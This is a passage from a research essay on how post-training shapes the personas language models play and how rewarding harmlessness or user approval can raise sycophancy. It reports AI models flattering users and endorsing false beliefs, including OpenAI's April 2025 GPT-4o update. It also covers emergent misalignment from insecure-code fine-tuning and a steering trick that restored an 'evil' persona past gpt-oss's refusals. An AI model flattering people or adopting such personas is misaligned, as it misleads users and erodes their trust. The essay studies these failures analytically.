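If post-training made other characters harder to evoke, these effects should shrink. On average they ranged from 0.76 to 4.96 times their size in the base model, so in some models they grew a great deal. The clearest example is Olmo 3, where supervised fine-tuning strengthened 157 of the 171 combinations of 57 attributes and three kinds of question. The change was uneven, however, and the effect of the person's gender weakened in all three kinds of question. DPO then scaled the effects more evenly. In the three models where the team could separate the stages, multiplying every effect by the same number described the DPO step far better than the fine-tuning step.

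A larger effect does not always mean a more accurate portrayal. A model that has become more certain about everything will show larger changes in log odds, and when Zhou and colleagues compared models with human surveys, the more responsive model sometimes matched people less well. Most of the attributes were also innocuous, so a model could become better at playing a cautious pensioner while becoming worse at playing a bully.

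*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that post-training narrows the range of personas a model can play. The researchers asked leading chat models to play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, and a judge model deducted points whenever a reply did not fit the character. The average scores were 3.21 for moral paragons such as Jean Valjean, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop came between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, so the models had trouble playing selfish characters as well as malicious ones.

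Yi and colleagues suspect that safety training is responsible, but they did not test base models. Villains may simply be harder to write, or rarer in the text that models learn from (they made up only 2.6% of the characters in the full dataset). The details also fit the flattery hypothesis poorly. The models had most trouble with deceitful and manipulative characters, and often replaced subtle malice with open aggression. If safety training did cause this, it suppressed scheming, which often involves flattery, more than bluntness.

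### Four traits traced through Olmo 3

Persona vectors can test whether a trait still has a direction inside the network, while prompts test what the model will do when asked. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from 17 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, after about 13 billion tokens. Before that, the model could not write coherently enough for the method to work, so the directions may have formed earlier.

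The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. They could still steer the finished assistant after trillions more tokens of training. Post-training had therefore not erased these traits. The same small Olmo 3 assistant that kept only a third of its base model's diversity could still become evil, rude or sycophantic when researchers pushed its internal activity along the matching vector.

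The team then applied the base model's vectors after each stage of post-training, and measured how much the trait score rose:

Δ = trait score with steering − trait score without steering

Supervised fine-tuning weakened the model's response to the "impolite" vector and strengthened its responses to the other three. The team thinks the first fell because the example answers were polite, and the others rose because a model that follows instructions is easier to steer. The responses to "evil" and "sycophantic" both fell later, during DPO, and the final reinforcement learning changed little. These results differ from the simple version of the hypothesis, which predicts that training that suppresses evil will also suppress bluntness and leave the model more sycophantic.

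The model became harder to make rude before it became harder to make evil, and when evil did weaken, sycophancy weakened too. The model learned politeness by imitating polite answers, which didn't require suppressing evil personas. The fine-tuning stage on its own seems closer to the hypothesis's prediction, since rudeness fell and sycophancy rose, but evil also rose.

"Impolite" also covers more than insults. One of the descriptions the team used to extract the vector was of a man who says exactly what he thinks because he believes that softening it would insult the listener's intelligence. This bluntness is close to candour, so when the vector weakened at the first stage, the model may have lost some of the candour that the café owner needs. The "evil" and "impolite" vectors also moved in parallel during pretraining, which suggests that the model partly represents malice and rudeness together,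 as the hypothesis supposes.

The main caveat is that Δ measures how much steering changes a model's score, which may not reflect its everyday behaviour. Suppose a model scores 10 for sycophancy without steering and 60 with it, so Δ is 50. If training raised the unsteered score to 40 and left the steered score at 60, Δ would fall to 20 even though the model flattered people more without steering. The fall in Δ at DPO therefore shows that the vector had less effect, but doesn't establish that users met less flattery.

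The team repeated the work on Apertus 8B, an open multilingual model with a different training recipe. Post-training generally suppressed less in this model, and vectors for "impolite" and "sycophantic" mostly kept working. But "evil" vectors from most of pretraining had almost no effect on the finished assistant. Post-training therefore suppressed evil more than rudeness, which is hard to explain if the two traits are tightly linked.

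### What two open models express, suppress and resist

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) extended the method from four traits to 53 in two open models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They scored each trait from 0 to 100 in the model's ordinary replies, then again under increasingly strong steering. A trait was "natural" if the ordinary replies scored at least 70 and steering added at most 10 points. It was "steerable" if it started below 70 and steering added at least 10. It was "intractable" if it started low and steering barely moved it, or if they could not extract a usable vector.

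Without steering, Qwen and gpt-oss were both empathetic, trustworthy and ready to admit uncertainty. Steering easily brought out sycophancy and impoliteness in both models, so neither trait was a strong default. Full steering added about 41 points to impoliteness in Qwen and about 33 to sycophancy in gpt-oss. Under the simple hypothesis, a model that has lost its rude characters should be a flatterer by default. These two models were not rude, but by this measure they were not flatterers either.

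That measure is coarse, however. A trait that scores 65 in ordinary replies counts as steerable, just like one that scores 5, so a model could flatter fairly often without flattery counting as natural. One of the two audited models also did the scoring. The team did not examine base models, so the audit cannot separate the effects of post-training from those of pretraining.

Evil in gpt-oss came closest to disappearing. The model refused to write any evil examples, so Zeng and colleagues had nothing to average into a vector. They instead extracted the vector from a public version of the same model that had been fine-tuned to be amoral, and added it to the original. The original's evil score then reached about 62, with very large variation between answers. Some answers still ended in refusal because the model's written reasoning identified that the answer was becoming harmful. Safety training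 had blocked the usual way of evoking the character, but the network could still express it.

### When fine-tuning damages the personas themselves

There is one kind of training after which personas do seem to degrade, and it is training towards harm. The measures come from Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*. A model plays many personas, and each persona rates the same moral statements several times. Let μ be the average rating that persona p gives to question q, and σ the standard deviation of its repeated ratings. Then:

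S = average over questions of the standard deviation of μ across personas

R = 1 / (average of σ over all personas and questions)

Susceptibility (S) is high when different personas give different answers, and robustness (R) is high when each persona gives the same answer every time. If a nurse always rates a statement 4 and a mercenary always rates it 2, both S and R rise. If the nurse's ratings vary between 1 and 5, R falls. Across many models, R depended strongly on which company had made the model, so the team suspected that post-training affected it. They thought S reflected pretraining and was left largely intact by current alignment methods.

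Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, applied both measures to four chat models before and after fine-tuning on insecure code, the training that Betley and colleagues had found to make GPT-4o broadly harmful. Each model played 100 personas, who rated 30 statements ten times. After the fine-tuning, S rose by 70% on average and R fell by 75%. (In the abstract for the ICML 2026 conference, which covered a slightly different set of models, Costa and Vicente gave 55% and 65%.)

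After the fine-tuning, the personas' answers moved to the extremes of the scale. GPT-4o's personas chose the highest or lowest rating 19% of the time before it and 73% after. The rise in S means that the personas lie further apart, but the differences between them had become cruder, so it doesn't show a richer range of personas. The models could still follow simple instructions and answer factual questions, so a general loss of ability is an unlikely explanation.

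In a control group of models fine-tuned on secure code, R fell by 60%, almost as much as in the harmful models, so narrow fine-tuning of any kind causes much of the instability. But when personas in the control models changed an answer, they usually moved it by one point on the scale, while personas in the harmful models more often moved it by two or more. In a separate test with a personality questionnaire, GPT-4o's S rose by 88% after fine-tuning on insecure code and by 1% after fine-tuning on secure code.

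All four models were already assistants when the experiment began, so it cannot show whether becoming an assistant had reduced the range of personas they could play. Costa and Vicente also examined Qwen3-235B's internal activity as it prepared to play 1,000 personas, and estimated how many independent directions the differences between personas occupied. Fine-tuning on insecure code made the model broadly harmful but reduced this number by only 10.5% at the final layer, where the effect was clearest.

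## How rewarding harmlessness could raise agreement

If the second premise is true, and prosocial personas do tend to be accommodating, developers who reward only harmlessness would also get a model that agrees more. This would be an indirect route to sycophancy. In the direct route, raters like agreement, so training rewards agreement itself.

The café owner would hear "Go for it!" either way, but the two routes need different remedies. Developers could block the direct route by finding raters who don't favour agreement. The indirect route could still raise agreement even if every rater judged only harmlessness, and judged it perfectly.

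Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out the mathematics of the direct route in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They do not discuss personas or harmlessness, but their main theorem holds for any behaviour and any reward, so it can be applied to the indirect route too.

### Training as reweighting

Preference training with a reward model usually balances two aims. The model should earn a high reward, and it should stay fairly close to the model it was before. For a prompt x and a reply y, the ideal balance is:

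π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y))

Here π_base(y | x) is the chance of the reply before this stage of training, r(x, y) is its reward, and β sets how strongly training favours replies with higher rewards. If β is 1 and one reply earns a reward one point higher than another, training multiplies its chance relative to the other by about 2.7. In this idealised picture, training only makes replies that the model could already give more or less common.

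Theorem 1 gives the effect on any behaviour. Let g be 1 if a reply shows the behaviour, such as endorsing a user's false belief, and 0 if it does not. Then:

average g after training − average g before = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

Z is the average of exp(βr) over replies from the model that training starts from, and the covariance is taken over the same replies. Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when this covariance is positive, which means that replies showing the behaviour have a larger average weight, exp(βr), than the rest, whatever the reason.

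Suppose a model endorses the café plan in 40% of its replies and mentions the rent in the rest, and that the endorsements have an average weight of 3 and the other replies 2. After training, the model endorses the plan in 0.4 × 3 / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2) = 50% of replies. If it had endorsed the plan in only 1% of replies at first, the same weights would have raised this to about 1.5%. Training therefore adds the most percentage points of agreement when the model initially gave both kinds of reply often.

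When β is small, the weight exp(βr) is roughly 1 + βr, so agreement rises if agreeing replies receive a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between these averages the mean reward gap.

Under stronger optimisation, a few replies with very high rewards can matter more than the average reward. Suppose every agreeing reply gets a reward of 1, while a correcting reply gets 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Correcting replies average only 0.5, so weak optimisation favours agreement. But at β = 1, where a reply with reward r has weight e^r, correcting replies have an average weight of about 15.7, against 2.7 for agreeing replies, so training favours correction.

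Much the same happens if developers leave the model unchanged, sample N replies and keep the one with the highest reward. This "best-of-N" method makes a behaviour more common if it is over-represented among the top-scoring replies.

### When raters prefer agreement

For the direct route to operate, the reward model must have learned to favour agreement. Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a chance of being preferred:

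P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y)))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reply that raters choose over another 73% of the time should have a reward about one point higher. Shapira and colleagues define rater bias as the log odds that raters choose an agreeing reply over a correcting one, averaged over pairs of such replies. If the model fits the raters' choices exactly and there is unlimited data, this average equals the mean reward gap between the agreeing and correcting replies.

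The bias can be negative even when raters choose agreement in most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters choose agreement in 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log odds are slightly below zero because the fawning reply's log odds are so far below zero. Raters who strongly penalize gross flattery could therefore keep the average reward for agreement down, even if they mildly enjoy being agreed with.

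There is good evidence that people enjoy sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. They also had more trust in the sycophantic model's competence and morality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

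The preference has limits. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants were less satisfied with an AI told to be objective than with an ordinary one (3.76 against 4.41 on average), but they also rated the ordinary AI higher than two deliberately sycophantic versions. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated replies to personal and workplace conflicts. Ratings generally rose from critical replies to affirmative ones, then fell for openly sycophantic ones. People seem to want support with some balance, like the kind and candid reply about the café.

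These participants were mostly judging an AI that was talking to them, whereas hired raters often judge replies to someone else. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a rater who wrote the prompt is likely to share any mistake in it, and will then prefer a reply that repeats the mistake. Separate raters would share it less often, so their ratings should produce a reward that favours sycophancy less. The study did not test this.

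The team measured how often existing reward models favour agreement. The prompts were factual questions where the user either added a guess, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure", or objected to the model's first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three open reward models, with between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the replies. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts, and the larger reward models did no better than the smallest.

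A separate test used best-of-N selection to check whether this gap predicts behaviour. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others. This matches the theory and shows that the direct route can occur in practice. But on most prompts the reward favoured correction, so these reward models did not favour agreement in general.

The 30–40% figure is also uncertain. The two sets of instructions may have produced replies that differed in confidence or warmth as well as agreement, and the team did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts had no false belief to correct, including one where the user guesses that the model's favourite colour is blue.

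### A penalty for agreement

If a biased reward raises agreement, developers could subtract something from the reward to cancel the effect. Shapira and colleagues calculate how much. Let A be 1 if a reply endorses a false belief and 0 otherwise, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average weights exp(βr) of the agreeing and correcting replies. The corrected reward is:

r_corrected = r − λA, where λ = max{0, (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀)}

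In the café example, m₁ was 3 and m₀ was 2. With β at 1, the penalty is log 1.5, or about 0.41, and the share of replies endorsing the plan stays at 40% instead of rising to 50%. The penalty does not change the relative probabilities of replies within the agreeing group or within the correcting group, so the model keeps whatever else the reward teaches about tone or detail in each. The team proves that no other policy stays closer to the result of ordinary training while agreeing no more than the earlier model did.

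The penalty only prevents an increase, so a model that already flattered people would keep doing so. It also needs a detector that recognises when a reply endorses something false, and training would tend to exploit the detector's mistakes. A user's belief may show only in how they frame a question, and a neutral reply can look much like mild endorsement. The team did not test the penalty in training, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

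### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a sycophantic assistant appears to be an example of the direct route. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had some 500 million weekly users. By 27 April, the company could see that the model was flattering users, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

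In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. It wrote in a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

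Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a correction one point above a flattering reply, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 1.5 points above the correction. If the main signal counts for 80% of the reward and the thumbs for 20%, the correction wins by half a point. If each counts for half, flattery wins by a quarter of a point. Neither signal has changed, only the balance between them. (OpenAI has not published the actual weights.)

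Thumbs ratings also come from the person who wrote the prompt, and Shapira and colleagues expect rater bias to be strongest in that case.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Small trials with users went well, as they would if users liked the flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release, and it went ahead because the other results were good. Its safety tests mostly covered malicious users seeking help with harm.

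Harmlessness training is an unlikely explanation for this episode. OpenAI says the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, so it became less harmless as it became more agreeable. If rewarding harmlessness had caused the increase in agreement, harmlessness should have risen too. However, the evidence is only OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, and the company did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery disappeared.

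### When only harmlessness earns a reward

For the indirect route, suppose instead that raters have no preference for or against agreement and reward only harmlessness. To see what Theorem 1 implies, treat each persona as one of four types, and suppose that a model before preference training writes as them in these proportions:

| | Accommodating | Blunt |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 40% | 20% |
| Antisocial | 10% | 30% |

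These numbers are invented, but they fit the second premise, since two-thirds of the prosocial personas are accommodating, compared with a quarter of the antisocial ones. Suppose the reward for harmlessness multiplies the weight of every prosocial persona by 9 and leaves the antisocial ones unchanged. The weights become 3.6, 1.8, 0.1 and 0.3, which add up to 5.8. Prosocial personas now make up 5.4/5.8 of the total weight, or 93.1%, up from 60%. Accommodating personas make up 3.7/5.8, or 63.8%, up from 50%, even though no rater rewarded accommodation.

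The theorem gives the same answer. The covariance between being accommodating and the weight is 0.8, and dividing it by the mean weight of 5.8 gives 13.8 percentage points. The mean reward gap is also positive, because 80% of the accommodating personas are prosocial and receive the reward, compared with 40% of the blunt ones.

However strongly developers reward harmlessness, accommodating personas can't exceed 66.7% of the total, which is their share of the prosocial personas at the start. The other third of the prosocial personas are blunt, and the same reward raises their share of the total from 20% to 31%. In this example, suppressing antisocial personas removes most of the insults but leaves many personas that would mention the rent.

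Developers can also change what they reward:

| What training rewards | Prosocial | Accommodating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60% | 50% |
| Harmlessness (prosocial × 9) | 93.1% | 63.8% |
| Harmlessness, and all bluntness (blunt × 2) | 91.1% | 46.8% |
| Harmlessness, and bluntness only in prosocial personas (× 2) | 94.7% | 48.7% |

Doubling the weight of every blunt persona more than removes the extra accommodation, but it lowers harmlessness by two percentage points because it also brings back some of the antisocial blunt personas. Doubling the weight of only the prosocial blunt personas avoids this loss and makes the model both more prosocial and less accommodating than rewarding harmlessness alone does. By the earlier definition, there was therefore no trade-off at the harmlessness-only model, provided that developers can give this reward. To do so, they would need comparisons in which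 the kind and candid reply about the café beats both "Go for it!" and "This is a stupid plan".

The agreement penalty gives a result between these. The formula sets the penalty on accommodating personas at about 0.57, which keeps their share at exactly 50% and leaves 91.5% of all personas prosocial.

The effect of rewarding harmlessness on agreement also depends on the starting mix of personas. If half of the prosocial personas and half of the antisocial ones were accommodating, the accommodating share would stay at 50% however strong the reward. If the mix were instead 20% prosocial and accommodating, 40% prosocial and blunt, 30% antisocial and accommodating, and 10% antisocial and blunt, rewarding harmlessness would cut the accommodating share from 50% to 36.2%.

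In the original example, the correlation between being prosocial and being accommodating is about 0.41, close in size to the link Lee and Ashton found between psychopathy and low agreeableness on the Big Five. If the correlation were 0.15, the size they found on the HEXACO, the accommodating share would rise from 50% to about 55%, instead of 63.8%. These figures are rough guides, because the human correlations come from questionnaire scores and the example uses two-way categories. But the human evidence is compatible with anything from a small effect to a fairly large one.

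Supervised fine-tuning could have the same effect without any reward. In the persona selection model's formula, the probability that a character would give the reply takes the place of exp(βr). If prosocial characters are nine times as likely as antisocial ones to write a gentle refusal, training the model to imitate that refusal changes the proportions of the two groups exactly as the reward did.

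### Can a trait rise without a reward?

Biologists use the Price equation, which has the same form, to describe how selection changes the average of a trait. If animals with a trait tend to have more offspring, the trait spreads, whether or not it helps them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning. In a small artificial system with a finite set of actions, the researchers rewarded only an action's quality and made a separate trait correlate with quality. The trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative, and the equation matched the change very closely. The trait could not change if none of the possible actions showed it.

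This confirms that the mechanism works where the correlation is known, but not whether harmlessness and agreement are correlated in real language models. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) partly tests this by changing a model's sycophancy and measuring its refusals. The researchers adjusted a sycophancy-related feature of the model's internal activity during fine-tuning, which made the finished model either more or less sycophantic. If sycophancy and harmlessness were tightly linked, its refusal rate should have changed too. But across 296 clearly harmful requests, the refusal rate did not consistently rise or fall as sycophancy increased.

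That counts against a close link between harmlessness and sycophancy, but refusing harmful requests is only one part of harmlessness, and the intervention targeted sycophancy directly. A reward that acted on whole personas might still change both together.

### When honesty and agreement share one scale

In the four-persona example, a character can be both kind and blunt. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, study a learner that cannot separate such qualities. The learner chooses between agreeing with a user's mistake and correcting it, then finds out whether the rater liked the reply. It assumes that raters like agreement with probability θ and honesty with probability 1 − θ, so it treats every sign that they like agreement as a sign that they dislike honesty.

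Let p_S be the true chance that raters like a sycophantic reply, p_H the true chance that they like an honest one, and s the share of the time that the learner agrees. Its best estimate is then:

θ = s · p_S + (1 − s)(1 − p_H)

The learner agrees with the user if θ is above 0.5 and corrects the user if θ is below. Suppose raters like 60% of sycophantic replies and 80% of honest ones. Honesty would earn more approval, but a learner that always agrees estimates θ at 0.6, which implies that raters would like only 40% of honest replies, so it keeps agreeing. A learner that is always honest estimates θ at 0.2 and stays honest. The outcome depends on how the learner starts, and here it keeps agreeing if it begins by agreeing more than 75% of the time.

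For a learner with the mistaken assumption, honesty is the only stable outcome if p_H > 0.5 > p_S, meaning that raters like most honest replies and dislike most sycophantic ones. A learner without the assumption settles on honesty whenever p_H > p_S. If raters dislike most replies of both kinds, the mistaken learner switches back and forth, because whichever kind it tries looks worse than the other.

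Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six chat models, including versions of Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT. For each of 100 combinations of p_S and p_H, a model made 50 choices in a row, with its ten most recent results in the prompt. All six were almost always honest when raters liked honesty and disliked sycophancy. When raters liked both, outcomes varied widely from run to run, and when raters disliked both, the models switched most often.

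The results fit the theory, but the models' weights never changed, so the experiment shows how models respond to a record of recent feedback, not what preference training does to them. The theory also assumes that honesty and agreement lie at opposite ends of one scale, which is the point in dispute. A reward model can score the kind and candid reply highly without scoring agreement lower elsewhere. Still, if training did confuse the two, rewarding honesty a little more than flattery would not be enough, and developers would also have to stop rewarding flattery.

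### Evidence from each stage of training

Both routes should raise agreement during training, but possibly at different stages. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open model families: SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. In separate tests, they checked how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, how often it took the user's side on matters of opinion, and whether its personal advice was excessively validating or indirect.

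Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' scores on every test were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In personal advice, supervised fine-tuning had raised the three scores from 41–53% to 74–84%.

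However, all three fine-tuned models abandoned correct answers less often than their base models did, so not every kind of sycophancy rose. For Olmo 3, the largest increase in siding with users' opinions came during the final reinforcement learning stage, after preference training.

These results weaken the case that rater bias is the main cause, at least in small open models. The bias does seem to exist, since in all three families the preferred answers in the training comparisons lay further along a "sycophancy" direction in the model's activity than the rejected ones. But it can be slight. Among pairs of replies written by people on Reddit, the one readers preferred lay further along this direction only about 52% of the time. Rater bias could also have entered earlier, because the older assistants that wrote much of the fine-tuning data had themselves been trained on preferences.

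The same measurements give a little evidence on the indirect route. Yang and colleagues scored each fine-tuning dataset along the sycophancy direction, including three that teach models to refuse harmful or inappropriate requests. In Olmo 3, all three scored slightly below the average for fine-tuning data. In Tülu 3, one scored well above the average and two scored below it. So the safety data does not stand out as sycophantic.

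But the measure is crude. In Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, school mathematics problems about people such as "Mr. Johnson" scored highest, which suggests that the direction partly tracks cheerful words and named characters. Adding the direction to Olmo 3's activity also barely increased its flattery in the main test. Even with a better measure, low scores for the safety data would not rule out the indirect route, because a refusal can make an accommodating character more likely without containing any flattery.

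## Do agreeable personas flatter more?

The third premise is that accommodating characters correct people's mistakes less readily than blunt ones do. If it is false, rewarding harmlessness could make a model more accommodating without making it a flatterer. Researchers have tested the premise by asking models to play characters who differ in agreeableness, and by fine-tuning models to sound warmer, then counting how often the models endorse what a user has said.

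### 275 characters and 4,950 opinions

Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, gave short descriptions of 275 characters to 13 small open models (0.6 to 20 billion parameters). The characters included a private equity partner who buys failing factories and strips their assets, and a therapist who helps victims of domestic abuse. Each model filled in a 40-item agreeableness questionnaire about every character, since the descriptions did not label anyone as agreeable.

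The model then played each character and responded to 4,950 opinions, on subjects from parenting to immigration. The user stated each opinion and asked for agreement, for example by adding "Don't you agree?" The model had to start its reply with a fixed phrase, which a program could recognise by its keywords. Agreement scored 1, disagreement 0, and partial agreement or disagreement 0.5. A character's sycophancy score was its average score over all the opinions.

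In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed with the user more, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.87. Of the other four, Qwen 3 0.6B agreed with everything whichever character it was playing. The remaining three had negative correlations, the strongest being −0.48 in OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B.

A correlation shows how consistent a pattern is, but a consistent pattern can still be small. To show the size, the table gives average sycophancy scores for the more agreeable and less agreeable halves of the characters in six of the models.

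| Model | Correlation | Default assistant | More agreeable half | Less agreeable half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| MiniCPM4 8B | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.20 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −0.48 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

The negative correlation in GPT-OSS 20B comes from a difference of only 0.015 between the two halves, so this model hardly responded to agreeableness at all. (The abstract gives the largest effect in any model as 2.33 standard deviations, but the largest in the paper's tables is 1.28. The tables are more believable, because their effect sizes fit the group averages.)

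The default assistant's scores are a problem for the hypothesis. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.36 without a persona and 0.05 on average with one. In all nine models with a positive correlation, even the more agreeable half of the characters agreed with users less than the default assistant did. If the default assistant agrees too readily because post-training gave it an agreeable character, a devoted therapist or a monk praying for the suffering should agree at least as readily. Shah and colleagues suggest that an explicit persona anchors the model's behaviour. A therapist has views about mental health that a user can contradict, while a default assistant may have no view and go along with the user.

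Shah and colleagues also combine the two scores into a "Trait-Truthfulness Gap", which is meant to flag agreeable characters who give up accuracy:

gap = (character's sycophancy − default sycophancy) × (1 + character's agreeableness)

The gap measure gives odd results when a character agrees less than the default assistant, as most did. The first bracket is then negative, so a more agreeable character gets a lower gap and looks more truthful.

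The main result is hard to interpret because the scoring counts any agreement with the user as sycophancy, even when the character might sincerely hold the same opinion. One user says that schools should abolish grades, for example, and a gentle character might think so too. The asset-stripper and the therapist differ in their values as well as in agreeableness, so some of the correlation may reflect which opinions they share with the users. The agreeableness score also leaves out straightforwardness, the facet on which flatterers score low.

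### Seven personas on two commercial models

False claims avoid the problem of sincere agreement, since a model that knows the facts has no honest reason to endorse them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Floor*, took false claims from a collection of common misconceptions and had a user assert them confidently. They compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Amazon's Nova Lite, which they describe as having had lighter alignment training. Each model answered without a persona, with a persona high in one of the Big Five traits, and as a sceptic who prefers "correctness over politeness". These are the shares of false claims each model agreed with:

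| Persona | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Nova Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 30% |
| Agreeable | 15% | 35% |
| Conscientious | 15% | 40% |
| Open to experience | 15% | 45% |
| Neurotic | 20% | 45% |
| Extraverted | 15% | 50% |
| Sceptic | 15% | 5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that Claude has an "alignment floor", a level of honesty that personas don't lower, and that Nova has no such floor. They also conclude that engagement and enthusiasm cause more sycophancy than agreeableness does.

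Each percentage comes from only 20 answers, which is too few to rank the traits. Nova agreed with one more false claim with the agreeable persona than with no persona, and with four more with the extraverted persona. Chance alone would produce a rise of four or more about 17% of the time. With the sceptical persona, Nova agreed with five fewer false claims than with no persona. The reported p-value for that drop is 0.046 on a one-sided test, but a two-sided test gives about 0.09.

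Zhang and colleagues reply that the pattern matters more than any single comparison. All five trait personas raised Nova's sycophancy, which they say would happen by chance only 3.1% of the time (0.5⁵). This calculation treats the five comparisons as independent, but they all use the same 20 answers from Nova without a persona. If those answers happened to be unusually low in sycophancy, every persona would appear to raise it.

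The engagement explanation doesn't fit all the personas either. The conscientious persona's instructions were to double-check everything and value accuracy, and the neurotic persona was cautious rather than enthusiastic, but both raised Nova's agreement more than the agreeable persona did. On a short personality questionnaire, Nova with the neurotic persona scored 1 out of 5 for neuroticism, lower than with no persona, so neuroticism probably didn't cause the change in its answers.

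The same questionnaire may help explain why the agreeable persona had so little effect. Nova scored 4 out of 5 for agreeableness without a persona, 5 with the agreeable persona and 1 with the sceptical one. Nova was already agreeable and had little room to become more so, and the large change came from making it less agreeable. But the sceptic's instructions also told it not to take claims at face value, which is almost a direct order not to be sycophantic. This makes it hard to attribute the result to low agreeableness alone, and the same problem arises when researchers turn a sceptical persona into a steering vector.

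The small sample also limits conclusions about Claude. If a model agrees with 3 of 20 false claims, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 3% to 38%, so this test could miss a sizeable persona effect. Claude may also have believed some of the claims. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) deals with this by testing a model only on questions it answers correctly when the user expresses no opinion.

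### Fine-tuning for warmth

A persona prompt lasts for one conversation, but a developer who wants a friendly product can train the model to be friendly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) studied how such training affects a model's answers. They expected that warm language in human writing often goes with a reluctance to contradict people, and that a model trained to be warm would pick up that reluctance too. This is close to the third premise, but it concerns a way of speaking rather than a whole character.

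They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and told GPT-4o to rewrite each reply as if it came from the user's closest and most supportive friend, without changing the facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies and asked them questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. In some versions, the user added a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

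The warm models' error rate rose by 7.4 percentage points on average on plain questions, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but on plain questions only one model's error rate rose by more than 10 points.

Much of this rise is not sycophancy, because a model that gets a plain question wrong is not deferring to anyone. Deference shows in how much accuracy a model loses when the user states a false belief:

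loss = accuracy on plain questions − accuracy when the user states a false belief

An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), includes the figures needed to work this out. The table shows the loss in percentage points for questions with no emotional or other context, and its last column shows the share of harmful requests each model refused.

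| Model | Change in accuracy on plain questions | Loss from a false belief, original → warm | Refusals, original → warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | −0.2 | 4.0 → 9.0 | 97.9% → 98.3% |
| Mistral-Small | −15.1 | 7.4 → 5.6 | 51.5% → 52.1% |
| Qwen-32B | −9.7 | 3.8 → 7.3 | 99.0% → 98.7% |
| Llama-70B | −4.8 | 6.7 → 6.4 | 95.4% → 93.5% |
| GPT-4o | −4.1 | 2.4 → 5.1 | 98.7% → 98.5% |

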